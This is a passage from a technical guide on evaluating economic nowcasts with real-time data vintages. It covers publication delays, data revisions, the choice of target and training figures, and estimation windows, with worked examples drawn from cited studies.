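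FRED-MD has had similar problems. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-MD*, vintages before August 2015 mistakenly contain new claims for unemployment benefit without seasonal adjustment. Since January 2016, the files have also left out the latest value of a consumer sentiment index under an agreement with its supplier. Forecasters could see that value elsewhere, so these vintages understate what they knew. Each series is worth plotting across several vintages before running a replay.

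However, the archive should keep some errors that were later corrected. The FRED Blog mentions an index of economic policy uncertainty that showed a 300 percent spike on 6 January 2021. Its producers corrected the error the next day. A replay of a nowcast from 6 January should include the spike, because a model running that day would have received it.

### Artificial vintages where no archive exists

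Many countries have no ready-made archive. Turkey is one of them, so *Big Data Information and Nowcasting*, a test of whether card payments and company transfers at a Turkish bank help to predict GDP, relies on an imitated publication calendar. For each series, the researchers listed a delay in months and a day of the month. Industrial production has a delay of two months and comes out on the 13th, so the January figure arrives on 13 March. The same calendar gives a different ragged edge depending on the day:

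| Series | Latest month on 11 March | Latest month on 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Business confidence | February | March |
| Purchasing managers' index | February | February |
| Industrial production | December | January |
| Number of people in work | November | December |

These two release dates affect accuracy. The Turkish researchers made five month-end nowcasts of each quarter's annual growth. For a linear regression, the mean absolute error fell from 3.1 percentage points at the second nowcast to 1.7 at the third. Industrial production for the quarter's first month was released between the two. When they repeated the exercise day by day, the largest improvement came on day 73, the day of that release. A calendar that supplied industrial production a month too early would move this improvement to the second nowcast and make the model look much more accurate there than it was.

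They also used year-on-year growth of unadjusted series. This was a sensible choice without vintages because it avoids seasonal factors that an agency estimated later, but it doesn't account for revisions to the underlying figures.

The calendar treats the bank's indices of consumption and investment as available daily. The payments data are available daily, but the researchers also divide spending by official price indices to get real growth, and they weight goods and services by their shares in official consumption figures. These official data are published later. On the tenth day of a month, that month's price index has not been published, so a stricter replay would use the last published index or a forecast.

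Forecasters can make artificial vintages at several distances from the target period to see how the error shrinks as data arrive. *Economic Nowcasting with Long Short-Term Memory Artificial Neural Networks (LSTM)* (Hopp, 2021), from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, does this for world trade. It counts from the last month of the target quarter, so the five vintages for the second quarter of 2019 imitate the data available in April to August. The table shows how many months of the quarter each vintage would contain, at the end of the month, for two typical series.

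| Simulated month | Distance | Series with a one-month delay | Series with a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Two months before | 0 | 0 |
| May | One month before | 1 | 0 |
| June | Month of the target | 2 | 1 |
| July | One month after | 3 | 2 |
| August | Two months after | 3 | 3 |

Hopp compared a neural network with a dynamic factor model, which relies on a few common factors, using 100 random selections of indicators for each of three trade series. On average, the network had the smaller error at all five distances and on both error measures, except for the root mean squared error for services exports two months before. Averaging the errors over the five distances would have hidden this exception.

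Hopp took publication delays from releases between April and November 2020, when the pandemic may have altered some timetables, and applied them to a test period from late 2016 to the end of 2019. Old release calendars and press notices can show whether the delays were the same in the earlier period, even where nobody kept the data.

For a short test, a forecaster may also be able to type in the old figures for the target and one or two important indicators from those press notices. A forecaster who saves every download from now on will have a real archive within a few years. Neither is necessary for a first look at a method. The British exports exercise, for example, uses today's data with imitated delays.

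### Late and cancelled releases

A fixed table of delays assumes that agencies publish on schedule. The US government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 broke that assumption. Shortly before it ended, Cooper (2025) counted dozens of postponed reports in *The Great Federal Data Re-Opening Of 2025*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had also stopped collecting some data. According to Metals Mine's *Do Government Shutdowns Affect Subsequent Data Revisions?*, it will not release several reports for October 2025, including those on jobs and consumer prices.

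Suppose a replay has an origin of 31 October 2025 and assumes a fixed one-month delay for payrolls. It would include the September figure, which was due in early October but had still not come out. The model would therefore have more recent labour market data than real forecasters had at the time.

Copying the delays from a single download can also make a model look worse than it was. On 10 November 2025, the latest payroll figure was for August, although in a normal year October's would have been available. If a forecaster had downloaded the data that day and imposed the same gaps on every earlier origin, the replay would have omitted two months of payrolls each time.

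A cancelled release leaves a gap in the middle of a series, and calculating growth rates creates more missing values. Without a price index for October 2025, there is no monthly inflation rate for October or November 2025, and no annual rate for October 2025 or October 2026. A method that can only handle gaps at the end of the data will fail, so the replay needs to handle this gap as a forecaster would have at the time. It can interpolate between September and November only from the day the November figure came out.

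The solution is to replace the fixed delays with a table of actual release dates. If r(i, t) is the date on which series i first had a value for period t, the replay keeps that value at origin τ only if r(i, t) ≤ τ. A cancelled release never meets this condition. Real vintages apply the rule automatically, as long as their keepers correctly record months that had no new release. When the 1995 government shutdown stopped the usual housing report, the Philadelphia Fed filled its December vintage of housing starts with the November data. This follows the as-of rule, because no newer data were available in December.

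Commercial databases may change their vintages after the fact. During the shutdown, the data vendor Macrobond (2025) calculated its own proxies for some missing US figures. It announced that it would replace them with official values and adjust its vintage data to include the newly released history. If the late figures were stored under their original due dates, the October 2025 vintages would contain numbers that did not yet exist. Anyone replaying that autumn can check for this by comparing a few values with the agencies' release dates.

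### Search data that change with each download

Search volumes appear without delay, which makes them attractive for nowcasting, but their past values can change. Google Trends reports searches for a term on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the busiest period in the requested range. It calculates the index from a sample of searches, so two downloads on different days can give different values for the same week.

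The scale depends on data from after the origin. Suppose searches for "unemployment benefit" stood at 40 and then 44 in two months of 2019, and the 2020 peak was ten times any earlier value. In a download that includes 2020, both months round to 4, and the 10 percent growth disappears. A forecaster can avoid this by requesting a separate date range for each origin, ending on that day.

The sampling noise is harder to handle, because users cannot retrieve the sample that Google would have drawn in 2019. Researchers often average several downloads. If the noise is independent between them, averaging ten cuts its variance to a tenth. But this gives the model a cleaner indicator than a forecaster with one download would have had, so the replay should average only as many downloads as the live method will. Repeating the replay on separate sets of downloads shows how much the result depends on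 the draw. If a search term improves the nowcast with one set but not another, the improvement is probably noise.

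## First-published or revised figures: what to train on, what to score against and how much it matters

An archive of vintages contains several values for the same reference period. The forecaster must choose one as the target, the value treated as the truth when scoring the nowcasts, and must also choose which values to train the model on. These choices are separate, so a forecaster can train a model on first releases and score it against today's figures, or do the opposite.

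### How the target changes the error

Suppose a model nowcasts growth of 2.2 percent. The agency first reports 2.0 percent and later revises this to 3.0. The error, measured as the outcome minus the nowcast, is -0.2 against the first release and 0.8 against the later figure. The revision of 1.0 accounts for the difference. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, writes this as an identity:

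later figure - nowcast = (first release - nowcast) + (later figure - first release)

The last term can be large. Kuang cites a 2011 update that deepened the estimated fall in US GDP during the 2007–2009 recession from 4.1 to 5.1 percent. In 2014, a revision changed the first-quarter estimate from growth to contraction, so a nowcast of slight growth for that quarter had the right sign only until the revision.

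Revisions can also change which model wins, as in these invented figures for quarterly growth:

| Quarter | First release | Latest figure | Revision | Nowcast from P | Nowcast from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | -0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Model P has a lower mean absolute error than model Q when scored against the first releases (0.20 versus 0.63), but a higher one against the latest figures (0.65 versus 0.23).

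If d is the revision and p and q are the two nowcasts, moving the target from the first release to the latest figure changes P's squared error minus Q's squared error by 2d(q - p). In the table this term averages 0.75, which turns P's lead of 0.36 into a deficit of 0.39. The ranking changes because Q tends to be higher than P in the quarters that the agency later revises upwards. That could happen if Q used tax records that the agency adds to its estimate only later.

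Economists classify revisions as "news" or "noise". A revision is news if nobody could have predicted it from the information available at the first release. It is noise if the first release was the true value plus a measurement error, which the agency later removes.

Revisions that are news are unrelated to any nowcast made beforehand, so on average they add the same amount to every model's squared error and leave the ranking unchanged. Revisions that remove noise reduce the errors, because a nowcast that cannot predict the measurement error will miss the first release by more than it misses the truth. Suppose a model has a root mean squared error of 1.5 against first releases, and revisions have a standard deviation of 1. Against the latest figures, the error rises to 1.80 if the revisions are news (the square root of 2.25 + 1) and falls to 1.12 if they are noise (the square root of 2.25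 - 1).

Revisions can also reinforce the first-release error. In an example from Kuang, the first-release error and the revision each have a variance of 1. If their correlation rises from -0.1 to 0.8, the variance of the total error doubles from 1.8 to 3.6.

A forecaster can check whether revisions are news by regressing past revisions on data available at the time of the first release. *The Use and Abuse of "Real-Time" Data in Economic Forecasting* (Koenig, Dolmas and Piger, working paper 2001, journal version 2003) does this for US GDP growth from 1980 to 1997. Early figures for employment, industrial production and retail sales did not significantly predict the revisions (p = 0.45). Adding the first GDP release as a predictor lowered the p-value to 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. GDP revisions in those years were therefore mostly news, with a hint of some noise in the first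 release.

### Which figure to score against

For US GDP, the main candidates are:

| Target | When it is available | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ("advance") release | One month after the quarter | It is the figure people react to | It rests on incomplete source data |
| Third release | Three months after the quarter | It includes more source data | Large revisions may still follow |
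| Figure one year later | A year after the quarter | Every quarter's figure has the same age | The latest year of nowcasts has no score yet |
| Latest figure | Today | It is the best estimate of what happened | It mixes figures of different ages and can reflect new definitions |

Koenig and colleagues scored forecasts of current-quarter growth for 1990 to 1997 against three of these targets. They took forecasts from a small regression model, which they estimated in two ways, and from the Blue Chip consensus. The consensus is the average forecast of a panel of professionals. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points of annualized growth.

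| Forecast | Advance release | Third release | Figure in January 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, trained on early releases | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| Blue Chip consensus | 0.99 | 1.20 | 1.48 |
| Model, trained conventionally | 1.07 | 1.27 | 1.71 |

The errors grow from left to right, but the ranking stays the same, as one would expect if the revisions are news. For the best model, the squared error rises from 0.61 to 1.96, so revisions account for about 70 percent of its squared error against the January 1999 figures. The 1.40 alone would make the model look much worse at predicting the next official release than it was.

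Later figures can be easier to predict than earlier ones. Croushore and Stark used a simple autoregression to forecast average US growth over the next four quarters, starting in 1965. With vintage data, its root mean squared error was 2.67 against the figures published one year after the forecast period and 2.38 against those of August 1999. If all the revisions had been news, the second error should have been larger, so some of them probably removed noise.

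Scoring against the latest figures can make a model appear to improve over time simply because the target changes. In data downloaded today, the figure for 1995 has been revised many times and the figure for last quarter perhaps not at all. If a replay covers both periods, its early errors include decades of revisions and its recent errors include almost none.

Some revisions also reflect decisions that no nowcaster could be expected to foresee. For example, estimated growth in US business investment between late 1989 and late 1994 fell from 5.7 percent a year in the 1995 vintage to 2.7 percent in the 1999 vintage, largely because of the switch to chain weights. Croushore and Stark therefore suggest that it may be fairer to score forecasts against figures published soon after the forecast, or against the last ones before the next comprehensive revision.

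Forecasters cannot wait for revisions to end before evaluating their nowcasts. Götz, Hecq and Urbain (2014), in *Combining distributions of real-time forecasts*, plot successive estimates of US output growth for each of three quarters and find many changes even after five years. They warn that the choice of target can substantially alter a study's results.

The target should match the purpose of the nowcast. A trader anticipating the next release needs the first figure. A central bank assessing the state of the economy will care more about a later one, although Koenig and colleagues point out that early figures also influence the decisions of households and businesses. A sensible evaluation reports errors against both the first release and a later figure of fixed age, such as the one published a year afterwards. If the models rank differently on the two targets, they probably differ in how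 well they predict revisions.

Forecasters with a short record can still estimate their errors against revised figures, because agencies' revision histories usually go back much further than stored forecasts. In an application to US consumer spending prices, Kuang had 53 past errors against first releases at a typical forecast date, but 258 past revisions. Kuang uses the longer history to estimate how revisions depend on the first release, and combines this estimate with the distribution of first-release errors. The method assumes that the agency still revises its figures as it used to.

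### Which figures to train on

Clements and Galvão (2018) explain in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* that, in a normal vintage, the most recent observations are first releases or have had only a few revisions, while those from a decade ago are much more mature. A forecaster who runs a regression on such a vintage therefore estimates the model mostly on heavily revised figures but predicts from figures that have had little or no revision.

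We can calculate the cost in a simple case. Suppose export growth equals true output growth plus an unpredictable error with variance s². True output growth has a variance of 1, and the first published output figure adds noise with a variance of 0.5. In long samples, where estimation error is negligible, three approaches give these results:

| Training data for output | Output figure used for the nowcast | Coefficient | Expected squared error |
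|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | Revised | 1 | s² |
| Revised | First release | 1 | s² + 0.50 |
| First releases | First release | 0.67 | s² + 0.33 |

The top row is a final-data design. Its error is too low because it leaves out the effect of noise in the early figures. The middle row approximates a vintage-data design with conventional training. The model in the bottom row was trained on early figures and gives them less weight, which removes a third of the extra error.

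Koenig and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that revisions themselves create the correlation a model learns. Suppose early employment figures are useless for predicting GDP, but the agency later revises employment and GDP using the same tax records. The revised series will then move together. A model trained on them will give employment a positive coefficient and apply it to an early figure that has no predictive value. Training on the vintage available at each forecast origin does not solve this, because most observations in each vintage are already heavily revised.

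Their solution is to freeze each row of the training data. The row for the first quarter of 1990 contains the monthly indicators as published at that time and the first GDP release for that quarter. When the sample grows, the forecaster adds a new row and leaves the old ones unchanged. The single-vintage rule for growth rates still applies. Freezing rows takes less work than collecting full vintages, since each row needs only a short extract from the publications from that time.

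If revisions are news, it is better to train on first releases of GDP even when the goal is to predict the revised figure. The revised figure is then the first release plus something that the indicators cannot predict, and including that in the training data makes the coefficients less precise but no more correct. In Koenig and colleagues' sample, the typical residual was 1.09 points with first releases and 1.51 with later estimates, which implies revisions of about 1 point. The gain should be small in long samples. For a model with one predictor, they calculate that training on first releases cuts the expected squared forecast error by 6.5 percent with 20 observations and by 0.7 percent with 200.

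Their own model had far more parameters to estimate. It predicted current-quarter growth from 15 monthly changes in employment, industrial production and retail sales, using data from 1980 onwards. These were horizon 1 predictions, because the previous quarter's GDP was already out. They simulated predictions for the 32 quarters from 1990 to 1997 and scored every version against the GDP figures of January 1999.

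| GDP figures used for training | Indicators used for training | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First releases | As published at the time of each row | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| First releases | First releases only | 1.29 | 1.59 |
| Latest at the origin | As published at the time of each row | 1.37 | 1.62 |
| Latest at the origin | Latest at the origin | 1.45 | 1.71 |
| January 1999 | January 1999 | 1.53 | 1.86 |

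Training on early releases reduced the root mean squared error by 18 percent compared with the conventional method in the fourth row. The method in the second row did worse than the one in the first because it ignored revisions to earlier months that a forecaster would already have seen. The replay is short and covers one model in one country, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the order of the first four rows is what the theory predicts.

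Surprisingly, using final data throughout gave the largest error (last row). Koenig and colleagues conclude that results from final data were fairly accurate for the conventional method but much too pessimistic for their own. Bias partly explains this. The final-data predictions were on average 0.58 points too high, and without this bias the error would have been 1.77, close to the conventional method's 1.71.

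Training on early releases has two weaknesses. If the agency changes how it compiles its first estimates, the older data reflect a relationship that no longer holds. And if revisions are predictable, the model's nowcasts will reproduce the systematic errors in the early releases. For example, if first releases are 0.3 points too low on average, a model trained on them will also be about 0.3 points too low relative to later figures, however long the sample.

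*Macroeconomic nowcasting (st)ability* (2025), published in *Expert Systems with Applications*, supports training models on the same kind of figures they are scored against. It reports the correlation between early releases and the forecasts from models trained on three kinds of data. Pearson's coefficient compares the values themselves, while Spearman's compares only their rank order.

| Training data | Spearman | Pearson |
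|---|---|---|
| Real-time vintages | 0.951 (± 0.033) | 0.953 (± 0.062) |
| Provisional figures | 0.952 (± 0.029) | 0.949 (± 0.064) |
| Current vintage | 0.905 (± 0.105) | 0.876 (± 0.161) |

The provisional figures did as well as the full vintages, which is useful for forecasters who can collect first releases but not a whole archive. The current vintage did somewhat worse on average and was much less consistent. However, the ranges overlap, and correlation doesn't measure bias. A nowcast that is always 2 points too high still correlates perfectly with the outcome.

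When the target is a later release, the 2025 study recommends training on revised data, whereas Koenig and colleagues would still use first releases. The better choice depends on whether revisions are news, meaning that early information doesn't predict them. If they are, Koenig and colleagues' argument applies, and their replay supports it because they scored it against heavily revised GDP. If early figures contain predictable errors, revised GDP is safer to train on. It is therefore worth running the regression of past revisions on early information before choosing.

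### Evidence on whether final data mislead

The best-known warning concerns the US index of leading indicators, a composite of series that are supposed to turn before the economy does. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) found a "substantial deterioration" in its performance when they used the provisional and partly revised values that forecasters had at the time. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim, the index did not predict industrial production in these real-time tests. The index is an extreme case, because its compilers occasionally change its components and can favour series that would have predicted past recessions.

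Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) later found that the index could predict industrial production in real time after all, and that a statistical summary of its ten components did slightly better. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) reports that the index had significant predictive ability one to six months ahead from 1989 to 2009. It also reports that some researchers combined real-time values of the index with final values of past industrial production, which hid the index's contribution. This is probably because the final production values included revisions that forecasters had not yet seen, while the index values did not. Using real-time vintages for only some of the predictors can therefore be as misleading as using them for none.

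Croushore and Stark's autoregression, often cited as another warning, performed about equally well overall with vintage and final data. Against the August 1999 figures, its root mean squared error was 2.38 with vintage data and 2.40 with final data. The gap was similarly small against two other targets, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Within five-year periods, however, the errors differed by around 0.2, and individual forecasts could differ considerably, as in 1976. Croushore and Stark suggest that the model's errors may have been large relative to the revisions, and they doubt that the result extends to other kinds of models.

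*Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001) explains why final data are unsuitable in principle for comparing a new model with forecasts that professionals issued at the time. The model must use the data available then, because final data include information the professionals lacked and may make the model's errors "deceptively lower".

Most forecasters use a replay to choose between models, so the ranking may matter more to them than the size of the errors. *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* (Pfarrhofer, 2020) tests whether the choice of data changes the ranking. The models predict interest rates, inflation and unemployment jointly from their past values. They come in three sizes, with fixed or drifting coefficients, and with or without a few factors that summarise a larger dataset. Pfarrhofer ranked the models once with vintages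 and once with truncated final data, and measured the agreement by a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for reversed ones.

For the United States, the correlation was close to 1 for much of the period, especially after 2010. It fell to around zero for forecasts one quarter ahead during and just after the 2007–2009 recession. For the euro area, the rankings one month ahead were sometimes reversed. A small model with fixed coefficients came first with final data and second to last with vintages. One year ahead, the two rankings mostly agreed in both regions.

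These correlations don't isolate the effect of revisions, because Pfarrhofer's final-data runs had complete data up to the origin, whereas the vintage runs also had missing values at the end of the sample. Publication delays are longer in the euro area, so they may explain much of the reversal. A final-data design that imitated the delays might have avoided that part of the reversal.

The overall rankings are also based on the whole predicted distribution, so an overconfident model can rank lower even if its central predictions are good. Pfarrhofer separately ranked the models by the absolute errors of their central predictions. One month ahead, the two US rankings had almost nothing in common before the 2007–2009 recession, but one year ahead they were nearly identical for most of the period. For nowcasters, who mostly report central predictions at short horizons, the US results are therefore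 less reassuring than the overall correlation suggests.

*Should forecasters use real-time data to evaluate leading indicator models*, a study of German GDP, found that the choice of vintage had minimal effects on the relative performance of indicator models. But final data could understate the role of surveys in the best combination of surveys with data on production and orders. That makes sense if agencies revise production and orders more than survey results, because final data would then make production and orders look more useful than they were at the time, without doing the same for surveys.

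### A shift in the predictors, or a data error?

Agyekum and Obese (2026) also found that the vintage had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on which predictors a model used. They forecast US consumer price inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead with eight models, four of them machine-learning methods, once with vintage data and once with final data. The target was revised inflation both times, so only the predictors and the training data differed. They tested the difference in errors for each model and horizon. Only one of the 24 differences was significant, and they dismiss it as a numerical fault.

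Agyekum and Obese then examined a random forest, which averages many decision trees, at the 3-month horizon, using SHAP values to measure how much each predictor moves the model's predictions. In the final-data run, the most important of the nine predictors was inflation in the PCE index, a price index for consumer spending, with an average SHAP value of 0.778. In the vintage-data run, its value was 0.039, and the forest relied on current consumer price inflation instead. The forest's error was still similar in the two runs, at 0.90 with final data and 0.92 with vintages. They conclude that the forest's reliance on PCE inflation was largely an artefact of hindsight.

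This conclusion depends on the revisions to PCE inflation being genuine, which is doubtful. As argued earlier, the largest revisions in the study look like base-year errors. A comparison across the series supports this inference:

| Series | Changes of base year in the sample | Standard deviation of revisions | Largest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price index | No | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Payrolls | No | 0.40 | 1.03 |
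| PCE price index | Yes | 3.18 | 11.15 |
| Real GDP | Yes | 4.51 | 15.13 |

The figures are in points of annual growth. Only the two series whose base year changes have very large revisions. There is no obvious reason for one consumer price index to need revisions thirty times larger than another.

If this is right, the vintage-data forest received a PCE series full of false jumps, and the low SHAP value for PCE shows only that corrupted data predict poorly. Timing may also have contributed. Each forecast origin is the day of the consumer price release, and the PCE index for the same month usually comes out about two weeks later, so the final-data run may have had a PCE figure that was not yet available.

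The same error could explain the largest accuracy gaps between vintages and final data. At 12 months, a linear regression on all nine predictors had a root mean squared error of 2.17 with vintages and 1.78 with final data. For the three models that used only consumer prices and unemployment, the difference was less than 0.01 at every horizon. To test this explanation, someone would have to rerun the exercise with growth rates free of base-year errors. Until then, the small gaps for those three models are the more reliable evidence.

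Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, ask whether the minutes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee help to predict the distribution of US growth over the next four quarters. Their benchmark model uses 123 public data series. Adding a measure of disagreement that appears in the committee's discussion but not in its vote reduced the forecast loss by 4.1 percent overall and 5.6 percent in the centre of the distribution. When they replaced only the public data with the vintages available at each date, the gain stayed the same.

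The minutes are not revised as statistics are, so the new signal was identical in both runs and only the benchmark's data changed. This makes the result easier to interpret than Pfarrhofer's or Agyekum and Obese's. However, it covers 70 quarters and a one-year horizon, and provides little evidence about nowcasts of the current month.

### When final data are good enough

A rough calculation can show whether vintages are likely to matter. Suppose a model's error would be s with final data, and using early figures adds an unrelated error of r. The total error is then √(s² + r²). This is 0.5 percent larger than s if r is a tenth of s, 4 percent larger if r is three tenths of s, and 41 percent larger if the two are equal.

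Agyekum and Obese's results for consumer prices let us check the formula. Their simplest model predicts that inflation will stay at its current rate, so any error in the current figure carries over fully into the forecast. Its root mean squared error at three months was 0.805 with final data, and revisions had a standard deviation of 0.095. The formula predicts an error of 0.811 with vintage data, and the actual error was 0.809. A forecaster of consumer prices could reasonably use final data instead of vintages. For US GDP, by contrast, revisions of about 1 point are larger than the 0.78-point error of Koenig and colleagues' best model when scored against the advance release.

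The calculation also shows why final data are safer at longer horizons. Forecast errors usually grow with the horizon, while the revisions to the latest data stay the same size. At 12 months, the no-change forecast of inflation had an error of 2.14, and revisions of 0.095 would add only 0.002 to it. At horizons 1 and 2, the forecast error is smaller, so the same revisions add more to it. The model also usually gives most weight to the latest figures, which are the least reliable.

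Rankings are generally more robust than error levels, but this depends on the models. Two regressions on the same indicators are subject to much the same revisions, so final data will probably rank them correctly. If one model relies on surveys and the other on heavily revised production figures, final data favour the production model. Rankings also need care in recessions, when Pfarrhofer's US rankings diverged most.

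Evaluating nowcasts on final data with simulated publication delays is therefore reasonable for lightly revised series, for comparing models with similar inputs and for horizons of a year or so. It is a poor way to estimate the error users should expect from a GDP nowcast, to compare a model with forecasts issued at the time, or to determine which indicators a live model would have used.

If it is unclear whether revised data are good enough, a forecaster can test them on the last few years. Vintages of the target and the one or two most heavily revised indicators are often easy to obtain for that period. Running the nowcasts twice, once with the vintages and once with the revised data, but with the same publication delays and the same target, shows how much the revisions change the errors and whether they change the ranking of the models.

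## Re-estimating the model: expanding and rolling windows

Once the data for each origin are ready, the replay is a loop that repeats the live forecaster's work:

1. Choose the first origin.
2. Build the dataset available at the origin, including its ragged edge.
3. Calculate growth rates, adjust for seasonality, treat outliers and standardise the series, using this dataset only.
4. Select the indicators, the number of factors and the strength of any penalty, again using this dataset only.
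5. Estimate the coefficients on the chosen window of past periods.
6. Predict the target at horizons 1 and 2.
7. Store both predictions with their origin, reference period and settings.
8. Move the origin one period on and return to step 2, until the data run out.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong at horizon 2. Some models predict two periods ahead directly, by regressing the target on the data a forecaster would have had at that horizon. In the exports example, the model for August uses June exports and July factory output. On 28 August, its last complete training row has June exports as the outcome, with April exports and May output as predictors. If the program selects training rows by the date of the predictors instead of the outcome, it will also train on July and August exports, the two figures it has to predict.

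### The first origin and the re-estimation schedule

The first forecast origin divides the data between estimation and testing. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, suggest a minimum of two to three observations per coefficient. A regression with 20 coefficients would then need 40 to 60 quarters before its first prediction. This minimum is low, because even with 60 quarters the regression's expected squared error, by the earlier formula, is a third above the variance of the noise.

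Attolico's replay starts after 108 quarters and produces 26 errors. If these are independent and normally distributed, the root mean squared error calculated from them has a standard error of about 14 percent. Starting after 60 quarters would give 74 errors and reduce this to about 8 percent. But the early errors would come from samples less than half the size of today's, so a model with many coefficients would look less accurate than it would be now.

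Some forecasters re-estimate only once a year and keep the coefficients fixed in between, while still adding new data every month. How much accuracy this loses depends on the window. Suppose a forecaster has 100 months of data and predicts growth with its past average, and the true mean shifts just after the annual re-estimation. Eleven months later, an expanding average updated monthly would have covered only 10 percent of the shift, while a 20-month rolling average would have covered 55 percent. The annual schedule would have covered none of it, so it loses much more with the rolling window. The replay should follow the schedule the live model will use.

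Stata's blog also lists a "fixed" scheme, in which the forecaster estimates the coefficients once and never updates them. This is usually a poor choice for a long replay, but it can help when the newest data are extreme. In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2020) used a model that combines monthly and quarterly US series. Its forecasts seemed "more stable and reasonable" with coefficients estimated up to the end of 2019 than with coefficients re-estimated on the pandemic months. They wrote this in July 2020, before most of the outcomes were known, so they were judging how plausible the forecasts looked.

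### Hindsight in the preparatory steps

Steps 3 and 4 belong inside the loop. Running any part of them once on the full sample lets later information into the predictions, as it does with seasonal adjustment.

| Step run once on the full sample | How the leak shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Standardising | Early predictions change when later data are added | Store the mean and standard deviation used at each origin, which should change over time |
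| Seasonal adjustment | The latest figures at each origin are smoother than a forecaster would have seen | Adjust the series again without the later data and compare the last year |
| Outlier treatment | The months treated as outliers are the same at every origin | List the outliers that the rule finds at each origin |
| Choice of variables | Unrelated series appear to improve the nowcast | Rerun the replay with random numbers as candidate indicators |
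| Number of factors | An early model contains a factor that only a later event requires | Plot the number chosen at each origin |
| Penalty strength | Accuracy falls when tuning moves inside the loop | Compare the errors with those from tuning at each origin |

Researchers can test the whole program for use of later data by picking a few forecast origins, deleting every figure after each origin from the raw files and running everything again. The new predictions should match the stored ones exactly if any random numbers start from the same seed. The test cannot detect choices that someone made by hand after looking at the full sample, such as a typed-in list of indicators, or hindsight in the invention of the method itself.

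The size of the leak varies a great deal. Standardising makes no difference to an ordinary regression, because rescaling a predictor just rescales its coefficient, but it does affect penalised regressions, which pull coefficients towards zero. Suppose an indicator has a standard deviation of 1 over 120 ordinary months, then falls by 15 in one month of 2020 and rises by 15 in the next. Its standard deviation over all 122 months is 2.2. Standardising with that figure shrinks the indicator by more than half in the data for every earlier origin. A ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, will then penalise the indicator almost five times as heavily in 2017 as it would have without the two 2020 months.

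Choosing variables on the full sample is more dangerous. If a forecaster has 60 quarters of data and 100 candidate series that are all unrelated to GDP, the best of them will typically have a correlation of about 0.35 with GDP by chance. Suppose the forecaster picks that series, estimates its coefficient on the first 30 quarters and tests it on the last 30. A useless predictor chosen without the test data would raise the squared error by about 3 percent. This one lowers it by about 7 percent, because the forecaster chose it partly for its chance correlation with GDP in the test period.

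Attolico's study of Singapore is careful but still contains a smaller leak of this kind. It recalculates the mean and standard deviation at each origin, but before the loop starts, it drops any indicator that fails a stationarity test over the sample. An indicator that failed only because of its behaviour in 2020 would therefore also be missing from the nowcasts for 2017. The effect is probably small, because the test uses only the indicator and not its relationship with GDP.

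Outlier rules usually flag values that lie far from the middle of the data relative to the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half). *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) calculates this range on the full sample, and the flagged values are concentrated in the two most extreme months of the pandemic. At a forecast origin in 2009, the same rule would have used a shorter history and might have flagged other months.

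The number of factors can also change over time. When the relationships among many series break, a method that estimates the number of common factors may find an extra one, because fitting the old and new patterns takes separate sets of factors. Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, notes that a forecaster could select the number again for each window, although the paper's theory keeps it fixed for simplicity.

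Attolico's validation window is a good example of how to choose penalty strength. It covers the last 12 quarters before each origin, and Attolico scores up to about 60 combinations of settings on it. Attolico then re-estimates the chosen model on all the data up to the origin, including those 12 quarters. Without this step, the coefficients would be three years out of date.

### When the mean shifts

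An expanding window keeps all past data, which makes the estimates more precise but also more outdated if relationships have changed. A simple case shows how large a change must be for a rolling window to be better.

Suppose a forecaster predicts a series with its past average. The series has a variance of s² around its mean, and the mean shifted by d at some point in the past. Of T observations, m came after the shift. An average over all T observations still gives a weight of (T - m)/T to the old mean, so it is off by d(T - m)/T. It also has a sampling variance of s²/T. Its excess squared error, on top of the unavoidable s², is

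(d(T - m)/T)² + s²/T

A rolling window of exactly m observations contains only new data. It has no bias, and its excess squared error is s²/m.

With T = 100, m = 20 and s = 1, a shift of 0.5 gives an excess of 0.17 for the expanding window and 0.05 for the rolling one. If the shift is only 0.2, the expanding window does better, at 0.036 against 0.05. The two are equal at d = 0.25. In general, they are equal when

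d² = s²T/(m(T - m))

The break-even value of d is 0.46 five observations after the shift and 0.20 after 50. Soon after the shift, a rolling window that fits the new regime has so little data that it is worthwhile only if the shift is large.

These differences are modest once we add the unavoidable error. For the shift of 0.5, the total squared errors are 1.17 and 1.05, so the root mean squared errors differ by less than 6 percent. A short replay could easily rank the windows in the wrong order.

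In practice, the forecaster rarely knows m. A window of fixed length is too long just after a shift and needlessly short many years later. According to *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026), fixed rolling windows mix old and new data for about one window length after a break. Rolling windows still beat the full sample in all of its simulations with breaks, and mostly did better as their length fell from 750 observations to 250. Macroeconomists rarely have that choice, because even 250 quarterly observations span more than sixty years.

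### Recent breaks and revised data

Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, tested the choice of window just after a break, with data still subject to revision. He simulated autoregressions that predict a series from its previous value, with 50, 100 or 150 observations before the break. He re-estimated the models each period to make one-step predictions for the ten periods after the break. The nine experiments included one without a break and others in which the coefficient, the constant or the size of the shocks changed. Each figure went through 14 revisions, which were either all news or all noise.

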